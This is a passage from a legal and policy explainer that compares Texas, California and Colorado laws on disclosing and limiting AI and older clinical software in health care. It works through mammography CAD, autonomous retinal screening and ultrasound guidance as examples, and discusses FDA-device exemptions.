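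Other firms read the clause much more broadly. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) gives software that identifies "potential abnormalities in imaging" as an example of what providers must disclose. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, the clause could affect virtually any AI system used in care. Hendershot Cowart's *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare* lists imaging analysis among the covered uses.

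The broad reading fits the text better. The phrase "used in relation to" determines when a provider owes a notice, while "interacting with" only describes what the notice should contain. This mismatch makes the statute's wording awkward in a clinic's notice, and clinics would do better to write that software helps the radiologist read the images.

The main terms of the two laws compare as follows.

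| | SB 1188 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | Inference definition |
| Trigger | Use for diagnostic purposes | Use in relation to care |
| Who gives notice | The practitioner | The provider of the service or treatment |
| Deadline | None stated | The date the service or treatment is first provided; in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
| Form | Not specified | Clear, conspicuous and written in plain language; a hyperlink is allowed |
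| Enforcement | Attorney general; licensing agencies after three violations | Attorney general; licensing agencies only after a finding of violation and on the attorney general's recommendation |
| Time to fix a violation | None | 60 days after written notice |
| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if knowing, $250,000 for knowingly using health information for financial gain | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation |

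HB 149 has larger penalties but a more forgiving procedure. Patients can't sue under it, the act presumes that a defendant took reasonable care, and a clinic that finds its own violation through testing or certain internal reviews may escape liability. SB 1188 has lower maximum penalties for most violations but no period for correcting mistakes. It also doesn't specify whether each uninformed patient counts as a separate violation. If each does, a radiologist who gave no notices could pass the three-violation mark in one morning.

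Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the difference between curable and uncurable violations is also unclear. A clinic that misses the deadline can send a late notice and change its procedures, but the patient will still have been told late.

### A mammogram in Houston

Suppose a woman in Houston goes for her yearly mammogram at a clinic that has used the same CAD program since 2012. Her family doctor referred her. A technologist takes the images, and the next day a radiologist she never meets reads them, first without the program's marks and then with them.

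The clinic should assume both laws require a notice. Neither has an exception for FDA-authorized devices or for software a clinic already owned. Under HB 149, the program probably counts as AI if its makers fitted its weights to data.

SB 1188 is more open to dispute. A clinic could argue that its program has no diagnostic purpose, because radiologists distinguish screening mammograms from diagnostic ones, which follow up a symptom or an earlier finding, and the FDA regulates software that marks suspicious areas separately from software that helps diagnose a lesion. This argument would be risky, because the only reason to run the program is to find cancer.

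Under SB 1188, the radiologist must tell the woman about the software, because the radiologist used it. The family doctor did not use it, and would have to give notice only for AI used in their own diagnostic work. If the radiologist were exempt because the woman is the family doctor's patient, nobody would have to tell her.

HB 149 is less clear about who must tell the patient. The act defines health care services as those provided by a licensed, registered or certified individual, which suggests the duty falls on the radiologist and perhaps the technologist. Norton Rose Fulbright says it falls on companies that provide health care. The simplest solution is for the clinic to give one written notice for everyone involved. Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that SB 1188 also allows a spoken notice, and advises providers to decide who will give it and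 where staff will record it.

Check-in is the safer time to give notice, because the HB 149 deadline may have passed by the time the radiologist reads the images a day later. The deadline is less clear for a longtime patient, because the clinic "first provided" her mammograms years before the law existed. The act would do little for such patients if that meant they were owed no notice. The cautious course is to notify each of them at the first visit after January 1, 2026. Repeating the notice every year would cost almost nothing.

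A hospital that uses a regression to predict sepsis can usually include a notice in its admission papers, and the HB 149 emergency exception gives it more time to notify a patient who arrives in crisis. An eye clinic has to consider a separate Texas law on biometric identifiers, which include a "retina or iris scan". According to Phelps Dunbar, that law applies when an AI tool captures such data to identify a particular person, so a program that only looks for diabetic eye damage should fall outside it.

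### Is a line in the intake papers enough?

The notice can probably go in the intake papers. SB 1188 doesn't prescribe a format, and HB 149 even allows a link to a web page. Norton Rose Fulbright quotes a legislative analysis of HB 149 under which providers could include the notice in forms patients sign at the start of a service.

The wording of the disclosure is a bigger problem. HB 149 applies when a provider "is" using AI, so Norton Rose Fulbright warns that telling every patient the provider "may" use it could be insufficient. Legislative history gives the warning some support. The bill as introduced would have let providers make health care disclosures through "entry waiver forms", but the enacted version omits that sentence.

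Another Texas law, SB 1964, requires state agencies and local governments to post standardized notices about certain AI systems. The Texas Legislature's *Amend SB 1964 on third reading* lets public hospitals and academic medical centers meet that duty with a "generalized statement" in consent forms that AI may be used. HB 149 has no such clause. The text of SB 1964, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Standardized Notice* (2026), limits this permission to "the purposes of this section", so a public hospital that relies on it could still violate HB 149. A court could instead infer that Texas legislators find general notices acceptable.

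A clinic that runs CAD on every mammogram can truthfully write "we use software to help find possible cancers". A large hospital with dozens of tools, each used for only some patients, can't be as definite unless it tailors its notices. Phelps Dunbar cautions that one consent form may not be enough if a provider uses different tools for transcription, diagnosis and treatment.

At least one malpractice insurer, the Texas Medical Liability Trust (TMLT), expects imaging practices to notify patients about AI use. Its *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* includes a model notice for "diagnostic and imaging tools". The notice tells patients that "your radiologist may use artificial intelligence (AI) software as a supportive tool", that the radiologist remains responsible for reading the images, and that the notice follows Texas law. It also includes a contact for questions.

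The model notice is good evidence of how the insurer reads the laws but weaker evidence of what medical practices do. Insurers have reason to recommend a notice even where the duty is doubtful. The model text doesn't distinguish a 1990s detection program from a recent neural network, and it uses the word "may" that Norton Rose Fulbright warns about. TMLT also offers a notice for multiple tools that asks for the patient's consent. Neither Texas law requires consent or entitles a patient to a reading without the software.

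The Texas Medical Board has said little about the state's two AI laws. The summary of new laws in the July issue of its *TMB Bulletin* (2025) highlighted bills on licensing, abortion and continuing education but neither AI law, though it linked to a longer list. The July issue of the *TMB Bulletin* (2026) did not mention AI. The Texas Radiological Society does not appear to have published advice on the notices either. SB 1188 directs the board and other agencies to adopt rules as necessary, so the board could settle whether older CAD counts as AI and whether a clinic may give notice on behalf of its radiologists.

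### The same mammogram in Los Angeles

A California clinic using the same program would not have to notify the woman. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak messages about a patient's clinical information. Those messages must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. According to Mondaq's *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, the law covers newly created content rather than predictions about existing data, so it would not cover the program's marks on a mammogram.

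The notice duty could still arise after the radiologist has finished. If a language model writes the woman's results letter and the clinic sends it unread, the letter needs a disclaimer, even if no software helped to read the images. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed provider reads and reviews the letter first, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) in the Journal of Medical Regulation. In Texas, however, SB 1188 requires the radiologist both to review the AI-generated record and to tell the patient about the use of AI.

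The Medical Board of California's *Agenda Item 8G* (2026) confirms that the state's medical practice act does not itself require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, though other California rules may apply to particular uses.

Louisiana's disclosure law is also narrow. Since August 1, 2026, it has required health care professionals to tell patients before recording any part of a visit for AI transcription, Phelps Dunbar reports. It doesn't cover a program that reads X-rays.

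The table shows how the notice duties in Texas and California probably apply to the six example tools, with the PHQ-9 split into its paper and tablet forms. Any message about an older tool's result is assumed to be written by a person.

| Tool | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 | California AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on paper | No | No | No |
| PHQ-9 on a tablet | Probably not | Probably not | No |
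| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Unclear | Disputed, probably not | No |
| Logistic regression sepsis score | Probably | Probably | No |
| 1990s mammography CAD | Probably | Probably | No |
| Retinal neural network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that answers patients' questions about their results | Only if a practitioner uses it for diagnosis | Yes | Yes, unless a licensed provider reviews the answer |

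### What is the notice worth?

The best argument for notifying patients about older software is that they otherwise have no way to learn of it, and so can't report that it missed a tumor. After receiving a complaint through a state website, the Texas attorney general can demand information about an AI system, such as the type of data used to train it, its performance measures and its known limitations. A clinic with a very old CAD program might struggle to answer, which is a good reason to ask its vendor for those records now.

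Giving notice also takes little work. A clinic can add a paragraph to its intake papers. Even a 30-second spoken notice would take only 20 minutes a day at a clinic that performs 40 mammograms daily. Finding out which programs count as AI takes more work, especially when a developer has gone out of business, but a clinic can avoid most of it by giving every patient a notice that covers all its software.

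But that shortcut removes much of the benefit. If every patient at every visit receives a statement that the clinic may use AI, the woman in Houston can't tell whether the software marked possible tumors on her mammogram, drafted the report or scheduled her appointment. The penalties encourage this kind of notice, because a clinic can be fined for telling patients too little but not for telling them too much.

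The harm would be greater if the notice discouraged some women from having mammograms or made them distrust a correct result. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes HB 149 as a response to concerns about privacy, bias and erroneous decisions, but its statement of purpose contains no evidence on how patients respond to notices. Asking patients whether they want to know about AI wouldn't show how they respond either. A clinic could test this by randomly giving some patients a general sentence and others a specific explanation, then comparing how many in each group understood what the software did and how many returned the following year.

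The specific explanation can be short. The Houston clinic could tell patients that a program marks places on the image for the radiologist to check, that most of these places turn out to be harmless, and that the program can miss cancers.

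## Does California still allow software that reads a scan without a doctor?

California probably still allows autonomous retinal screening, as long as a doctor orders the test and decides what to do about the result. But AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, makes this less certain. Starting January 1, 2027, it forbids clinics to use AI to "independently perform" work that only licensed professionals may legally do. A device that checks a diabetic patient's eyes without a clinician interpreting the photographs comes close to doing that.

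AB 1979 also requires a business that offers consumers a "health care chatbot" to follow California's medical privacy law as if it were a health care provider, but AB 1979 does not regulate the chatbot's advice. The clinical provisions of AB 1979 are much broader, and they are the ones that affect older software.

### What the clinical provisions require

GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the text as signed. The clinical provisions apply to health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices, which have three duties:

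- They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a "clinical decision support system" informs a patient's care.
- They may not use a tool, system or device that includes AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law requires a licensed person to perform.
- They may not use such a tool to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in performing such a function.

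The two bans do not stop supervised trainees from using these tools. The section doesn't mention pharmacies or supermarkets, so it may not cover a screening kiosk in a shop. The older ban on practicing medicine without a license would still apply.

California defines a clinical decision support system as an AI system that produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. SB 503, a bias law signed at about the same time, uses the same definition, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The FDA's exemption for decision support excludes software that analyzes images, but California's definition includes it. Mammography software from the 1990s is therefore a decision support system in California if it counts as AI.

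The duty to protect clinicians' judgment should be easy to meet for most older tools. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before seeing the program's marks, and may ignore them, can still use their own judgment. A hospital could breach the duty if it ordered nurses to start treatment after every alert from its sepsis score and disciplined those who disagreed.

The law doesn't protect those nurses directly. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, notes that Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, on the day he signed AB 1979. The July version of the vetoed bill would have barred employers from punishing workers solely for overriding clinical software or relying on it, and required clinics to tell staff how the software worked.

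### From "solely" to "independently"

The bill's main rule changed repeatedly between March and August 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), a news organization's record of the bill, includes each version and many of the committee analyses. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each version would have meant for an autonomous retinal test.

| Version | Main rule | Effect on an autonomous retinal test |
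|---|---|---|
| March 19 | No AI for any activity that requires professional judgment | Probably banned |
| April 9 | No AI that replaces professional judgment | Disputed |
| April 23 | No clinical decision based solely on the software's output | Allowed only if the doctor also relied on something else |
| July 2 | No AI that independently performs a licensed function | Disputed, probably allowed |
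| August 20, as signed | The same ban, with a new definition of decision support | Disputed, probably allowed |

The March version was the broadest. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) summarizes it as a ban on AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment". Taken literally, the ban would have covered computer-aided detection on mammograms, because reading a mammogram takes professional judgment even when software only helps.

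In April, the California Assembly's privacy committee replaced the ban with the rule against decisions based "solely" on software. That version counted assessing a patient's condition as a clinical decision. A family doctor who saw a negative retinal result and told the patient to come back in a year might have broken the rule, because the doctor would usually have had no other information about the retina.

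In June, legislators amended the bill so that a professional only had to retain the ability to exercise independent judgment, rather than actually exercise it. The bill's definition of a clinical decision gave educating patients and assessing their condition as examples, and Senate Health Committee staff then objected that these were not clearly decisions. The July version dropped the definition and the word "solely", and added the ban on AI that independently performs a licensed function.

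The August amendments rewrote the definition of a clinical decision support system. The July version covered any "automated decision system", a term that expressly included statistical modeling and excluded calculators. The signed version covers only AI systems, using California's existing definition of AI, which is based on inference. A logistic regression for sepsis is probably still covered, but its developer now has an argument for exclusion that it would not have had under the July version. A fixed-rule alarm is probably not covered. The Medical Board of California's August analysis describes the July version, so it is out of date on this point.

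Legislators also weakened enforcement. Under the June version, licensed facilities faced misdemeanor penalties of up to $1,000, 180 days in jail or both, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unfair competition. The signed text drops these provisions. The state's medical boards handle violations by doctors, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The section sets no specific penalty for hospitals, but prosecutors could still try using California's general unfair competition law, which covers many kinds of unlawful business practices.

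### What the supporters wanted and the opponents feared

The nurses' union that sponsored the bill wanted a clear line between human and machine work. California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet from March, describes a ban on using AI for activities that need a licensed professional's clinical judgment. The union later argued to legislators against a "human in the loop", meaning a clinician who merely signs off on software's decisions, and asked for a "human in command". It also told them that the bill would not ban supportive tools.

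Mia Bonta, the author of AB 1979, cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without help, 76% to 78% with help from a well-designed model, and 62% with help from a deliberately biased one. Explanations of how the biased model reached its answer did not solve the problem. The experiment is good evidence that bad software can mislead clinicians, but it is awkward support for the bill because the bill's main remedy is to preserve those clinicians' judgment.

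National Nurses United, the union's national organization, quoted Bonta at final passage as saying that technology "should not replace human decision-making in health care".

Opponents worried mostly about tools that hospitals already used. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, an alert from the state's hospital association, Farouk (2026) urged Assembly members to vote no in May and defended software that detects cancer early or warns staff that a patient is deteriorating. Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital group, objected that a hospital couldn't "ensure" that no clinician relied solely on software. The July version requires only "reasonable steps", which largely answers that complaint.

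A coalition that included the California Radiological Society, the telehealth group ataAction, Kaiser Permanente and the records company Epic complained that the April version would force clinics to inventory and legally reassess existing tools, including those for imaging. The coalition's members expected to redesign or disable some of these tools. It also pointed out that clinicians had for years used machine learning to help interpret images.

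AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, came closest to raising the concern about older software when it said that the definition of decision support could unintentionally cover imaging tools, heart monitors and continuous glucose monitors, which the FDA already oversees. It added that most AI devices use locked algorithms. The August amendments did not exempt such devices. Whether FDA authorization preempts California's ban is a separate question.

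The California Hospital Association dropped its opposition, and its *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as "neutral as amended". AdvaMed, the radiologists and ataAction were still listed as opponents in late August. The Assembly passed the April version by 48 votes to 15 and the final one by 66 to 10, which suggests the amendments reassured many members. The published committee analyses do not appear to discuss devices that read an image without a clinician.

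### How autonomous retinal screening works

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina for years before a patient notices any change in vision. Treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness, so doctors recommend regular eye exams, but many patients miss them. A device in the family doctor's office removes the need for a separate appointment, at least for patients whose result is negative.

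The FDA authorized the retinal device IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, in 2018. Its De Novo authorization covers adults with diabetes aged 22 or older who have no known diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). A staff member photographs each eye twice with a retinal camera, once centered on the area of sharpest vision and once on the optic nerve. The software checks the quality of the photographs and prompts the staff member to retake them if it is too low. Neural networks then detect signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another step combines their outputs into one result.

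The software reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy. If it did, the patient should see an eye specialist; if not, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs remain too poor, the software gives no result. The device does not test for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result does not replace a full eye examination.

### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience photographing eyes operated the camera after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients. Specialists at a reading center in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the software's results.

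The main analysis covered 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

| | Software positive | Software negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None or mild | 65 | 556 | 621 |

These counts give the 87% sensitivity reported earlier and a specificity of 90%. The published specificity is 91% because the researchers adjusted it for having recruited extra high-risk patients. Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded the targets set before the trial, which were 85% and 82.5%. The software produced a result for 96% of the patients whose eyes could be graded.

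These were good results for a device run by beginners, but they don't show that screening saved anyone's sight. The company that made the device paid for the trial, and its founder led the research, although outside specialists set the reference standard.

How often a result is wrong also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's unadjusted rates, about 87 of those 100 would test positive, but so would about 95 of the other 900, so roughly half of the positive results would be false. Only about 13 of the 818 negative results would be wrong. A specialist would soon correct the false positives, but the missed cases might not be discovered until the next test.

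### What later studies found about access

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an autonomous test during a diabetes visit or a referral for an ordinary eye examination. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. Among those whose autonomous test was abnormal, 64% saw an eye specialist. The 100% completion rate results partly from the design, because patients took the test during a visit they were already attending. All the participants were younger than the FDA's minimum age for the device.

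*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Huang et al., 2024) compares Johns Hopkins primary care sites that adopted an autonomous device with sites that did not. From 2019 to 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly eye test rose 7.6 percentage points more at the sites with the device. For Black patients, the share rose 12.2 points at those sites and fell slightly at the others. The sites did not adopt the device at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

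The evidence most relevant to AB 1979 comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Dow et al., 2023) compared how often patients who screened positive then went to a university eye clinic. When people read the photographs, which took up to a week, 12% of those patients went. With IDx-DR, which returned results within 48 hours, 36% did. This study wasn't randomized either, but it suggests that adding a human reader to satisfy the law could cause some patients to miss treatment if the reader is slow.

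### The case that the ban applies

AB 1979's ban applies if the device independently performs a function that only a licensed person may perform, such as diagnosis. California's Business and Professions Code defines diagnosis as using any method or device, including a machine, to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. The Medical Board of California wrote in August that AI may not practice medicine, and gave diagnosing a patient as an example.

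The device also seems to act independently. When the FDA authorized it in 2018, the agency stressed that no clinician needs to interpret the image or the result. The billing code that US clinics use for it describes an autonomous analysis and report. Family doctors usually can't check the result, because few are trained to grade retinal photographs. An optometrist would clearly need a license to do the same work.

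Negative results are the hardest to defend. A patient with a positive result sees a specialist, who makes the diagnosis, but one with a negative result may go a year without any licensed person looking at the retina. The 25 patients the software wrongly cleared in the trial would have been in that position.

The bill's history also gives this reading some support. The union that sponsored the bill told legislators that a clinic could not use AI in place of a licensed clinician for a task that legally requires one. A sponsor's statement doesn't bind a court, but this one reads naturally as an explanation of the word "independently".

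### The case that the device only returns a test result

The device could instead be compared to an automated laboratory analyzer. A doctor orders a blood test, a machine measures the sample, and the doctor decides what the number means for the patient. The FDA authorized the retinal device for use by health care providers, who can likewise decide what its result means for the patient. The doctor knows whether the patient has blurred vision or poorly controlled diabetes, can refer the patient despite a negative result, and remains responsible for the decision.

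Many clinics use a small machine to measure long-term blood sugar from a drop of blood, and a trained assistant can run it under a doctor's supervision. This machine is a better comparison for the retinal device than a large laboratory, where California generally requires licensed staff to run tests. Some simple tests even identify a condition, such as a throat swab for strep. The retinal device differs from these tests mainly in using a far more complicated method, and nothing in AB 1979 makes that complexity decisive.

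California's broad definition of diagnosis also helps clinics here. It expressly includes taking blood pressure, which medical assistants, whom the state does not license, do every day, often with an automatic cuff. Ordinary clinics could not function if every step within the definition required a license. The law must therefore distinguish between producing a result under a doctor's supervision and diagnosing the patient.

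AB 1979 draws a similar distinction. It describes a decision support system as one that may produce a "classification" to aid diagnosis, and it allows clinics to use such systems if clinicians keep their independent judgment. If producing a classification were the same as making a diagnosis, much of that permission would be pointless. Legislators also dropped the rule against relying "solely" on software. That rule would have covered the retinal test more clearly than the final wording does.

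The test-result argument is the stronger one if a doctor orders the test, receives the result and decides what happens next. It is much weaker if clinic staff hand patients a printed result with no doctor involved. It is also weaker for software that issues a finished radiology report, as Oxipit's ChestLink, sold in Europe, does for chest X-rays it classifies as normal. Writing a radiology report is a licensed professional's work, so a California hospital that let software issue one alone would have little defense against the ban.

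Another bill, SB 903, could have made the line clearer for mental health questionnaires. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would have let AI score them but required professional judgment to interpret the results. Newsom vetoed that bill as well.

A clinic that wants to keep its retinal device can reduce the risk without spending much. The doctor who ordered the test can review each result, record the decision, and refer any patient with symptoms regardless of the result. The clinic can also send a sample of negative photographs to an eye specialist to help it notice if the software becomes less accurate on its patients. Having a specialist read every photograph would remove most of the legal doubt, but the clinic would then have much less reason to use the device.

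### Software that coaches the person holding the probe

The ban on guiding unlicensed staff raises a different problem, because some ultrasound software guides a beginner in capturing a scan rather than interpreting it. Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in 2020, analyzes the live image of the heart, shows the user how to move or tilt the probe and how close the image is to a usable one, and saves the image automatically when it is good enough. A heart specialist reads the images later.

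In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (Narang et al., 2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each used the software to scan 30 patients. Expert reviewers judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 237 of the 240 patients, and the size of the right pumping chamber in 222. The study tested whether nurses could capture usable images, and experts still read them.

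The ban on guiding unlicensed staff does not apply when a California nurse uses the software, because nurses are licensed. Medical assistants are unlicensed and the software clearly guides them, so whether the ban applies depends on whether the law requires a license to take the scan. California does not license ultrasound technicians, so a trained assistant working under a doctor's supervision is probably allowed to take the images, with or without the software. The doctor would still have to interpret them.

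The same reasoning protects the staff member who photographs retinas while IDx-DR checks the image quality. California expressly allows unlicensed assistants in eye practices to take such photographs under supervision, which suggests that photography is not itself a licensed function. X-rays are different because California restricts who may operate the machine. Using software to guide an assistant without the required credentials through a mammogram could well break the law, even if a radiologist read every image.

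The ban also makes sense outside imaging. Medical assistants in California may not assess callers' symptoms and decide how urgently they need care. The ban keeps a clinic from getting around that limit by giving an assistant an AI system that chooses the questions and announces the decision. A fixed script that did the same would probably fall outside AB 1979 because it wouldn't be AI, but the assistant would still be doing work that requires a license.

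The table applies AB 1979 to tools a California clinic might already own. The entries are interpretations because the law has not yet taken effect.

| Tool | Must the clinic protect clinicians' judgment? | Do the bans prevent its use? |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on a tablet | Probably not, because it is probably not AI | No |
| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Probably not, for the same reason | No |
| Logistic regression sepsis score | Probably | No, if a clinician decides on treatment |
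| 1990s mammography CAD | Probably | No, because a radiologist reads the images |
| Retinal device, with a doctor ordering the test and receiving the result | Yes | Probably not |
| Retinal device, with no doctor involved | Yes | Probably |
| Ultrasound guidance used by a nurse | Only if its analysis helps with diagnosis or treatment | No |
| Ultrasound guidance used by a medical assistant | The same | Probably not, under supervision |
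| Chatbot that diagnoses a clinic's patients without review | Yes | Yes |

### What the licensing boards have said

As of early December 2026, no California board appears to have published guidance on what "independently perform" means. The Medical Board of California took a neutral position on the bill. Both sides of the retinal argument can cite the board's August analysis, because it also states that the existing medical practice act does not prohibit doctors from using tools such as AI. A doctor also does not have to see the patient in person, as long as the care meets the professional standard. A doctor who relies on a device with published accuracy figures, for the kind of patient it was tested on, would have a good case that the care meets that standard.

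The state's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, supported the bill. Most health licensing boards told legislators they expected more complaints but couldn't estimate how many, because nobody has data on how often clinics misuse AI. The Medical Board warned that having to seek an injunction could lead to major litigation costs. A short statement that a doctor may order an autonomous test and act on its result would cost much less, and clinics could use it before January 1.

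## Do exemptions for FDA-regulated devices solve the problem?

Exempting FDA-regulated devices solves part of the problem by sparing products that the FDA already oversees, such as mammography software, from a second set of rules. But simple scores that the FDA considers too harmless to review can still be subject to state duties, and the exemption may cover a chatbot that has FDA clearance. Colorado's legislators included such an exemption in a 2024 act that never took effect and in the 2026 act that replaced it.

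### Colorado's first set of exemptions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was a response to discrimination by software, not to chatbots. It used the inference definition and applied its main duties to "high-risk" AI, meaning AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing and health care services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, notify people, and explain decisions that went against them.

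A CAD mark could be a substantial factor if it led a radiologist to call a woman back for more tests. But the act exempted three kinds of health software:

- AI that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved, authorized or cleared
- AI that met federal standards at least as strict as the act, including those of the office that certifies electronic patient records
- AI-generated care recommendations from an organization covered by the privacy law HIPAA, if a provider had to act on them and they were not "considered to be high risk"

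The HIPAA exemption did very little, because it did not cover high-risk systems, and nearly all of the act's duties applied only to those. A hospital that used a regression to decide who got an intensive care bed could not have relied on the exemption. Anyone who claimed an exemption also had to prove that it applied.

### Why Colorado replaced the act

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act "with reservations" after industry groups had urged a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to refine the act before it took effect. He also invited Congress to replace it with a national scheme, according to *Colorado governor throws down the gauntlet on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

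Agreeing on changes took two years. A bill to soften the act failed in committee in May 2025. At a special session that August, legislators agreed only to delay the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Manatt's *CO Enacts “High-Risk” AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*. Polis then convened another working group, which unanimously backed a new framework in March 2026.

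By then the federal government also opposed the act. In December 2025 President Trump criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in Executive Order 14365, which gave Colorado's act as an example. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened in support of xAI. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, conceded in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first version had been "pretty aggressive".

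The new exemption for devices owes more to the state's life sciences industry than to this pressure, none of which was mainly about older medical software. In its *2026 Colorado Legislative Session Wrap-Up* (2026), the Colorado BioScience Association reports that it worked with the bill's sponsors to include the exemption before they introduced the bill. The trade group wanted to spare device makers state requirements that duplicate or conflict with federal ones.

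### A wider definition with wider exemptions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of relying on a definition of AI. The term covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", such as a score or classification, that helps someone make a decision about a person.

This definition covers more old software than the 2024 one because it doesn't require the technology to infer anything. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, point out that a program would qualify if it merely checked whether an answer fell within an acceptable range. A fixed-rule sepsis alarm works this way, so it falls within the new definition, though it probably fell outside the 2024 one.

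The act excludes calculators without defining them. A tablet that only adds up the nine answers of the PHQ-9 is probably a calculator. If the tablet also labels the patient "moderately depressed", it produces a classification, and the exclusion is less certain to apply.

Chatbots get a more generous exclusion. The definition leaves out technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, if nobody markets or sets it up for consequential decisions and a use policy prohibits using its content for them. The definition therefore covers the sepsis alarm but not a general-purpose chatbot with suitable terms of service.

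| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer | Any computation on personal data that helps with a decision about a person |
| Link to the decision | A "substantial factor" | More than a trivial factor, and one that affects the outcome |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk programs, yearly impact assessments, notices | Notices, explanations and human review after adverse decisions, developer documentation, records |
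| FDA devices | Exempt if approved, authorized or cleared | Exempt if "subject to oversight" by the FDA |
| Organizations covered by HIPAA | Exempt only for recommendations that are not high risk | Exempt except for employment decisions, but must give patients a general notice |
| Certified patient record software | Exempt if the federal standards are strict enough | No exemption |

Lawyers disagree about whether health care gained or lost from the change. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado’s Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) calls the new exemptions narrower and warns clients not to rely on earlier advice. Ropes & Gray describes the HIPAA exemption, which most clinics will use, as much wider than before, and the law's text supports this. Snell & Wilmer is right that the exemption for certified records is gone, but the loss matters less than it seems because HIPAA-covered hospitals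 and the companies that handle patient data for them are exempt.

The HIPAA exemption also has limits. It covers a health care provider only if they operate from a location in Colorado, so a doctor in Utah who treats a Denver patient by video doesn't qualify. HIPAA may not cover a cash-only therapist who never bills insurers electronically, in which case the therapist would have to meet all of the act's requirements.

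Exempt clinics must still give patients "a general notice of use of advanced technologies", so a Denver clinic whose only relevant software is an FDA-cleared CAD program should give the notice despite the device exemption. The act doesn't define advanced technologies, and it lets clinics combine the notice with others about patients' rights. The notice is even less demanding than the Texas ones, since the act sets no deadline and doesn't require clinics to describe any particular tool.

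The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Under the HIPAA exemption, six sections of the act don't apply, including the one that gives businesses 60 days to fix a violation. Another clause makes any violation of the act a deceptive trade practice. Read literally, the act might give a clinic that forgot to provide its general notice no right to a warning, although a company with much heavier duties would usually get one.

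### Four ways to repair a broad law

Colorado's two acts show how much the wording of a device exemption matters. The 2024 text required an actual FDA decision, so it would not have exempted a product under the FDA's enforcement discretion. The 2026 text requires only that a device be "subject to oversight". A maker could argue that such a product qualifies because the FDA could start enforcing its rules at any time. The attorney general could reply that the FDA isn't overseeing the product in practice.

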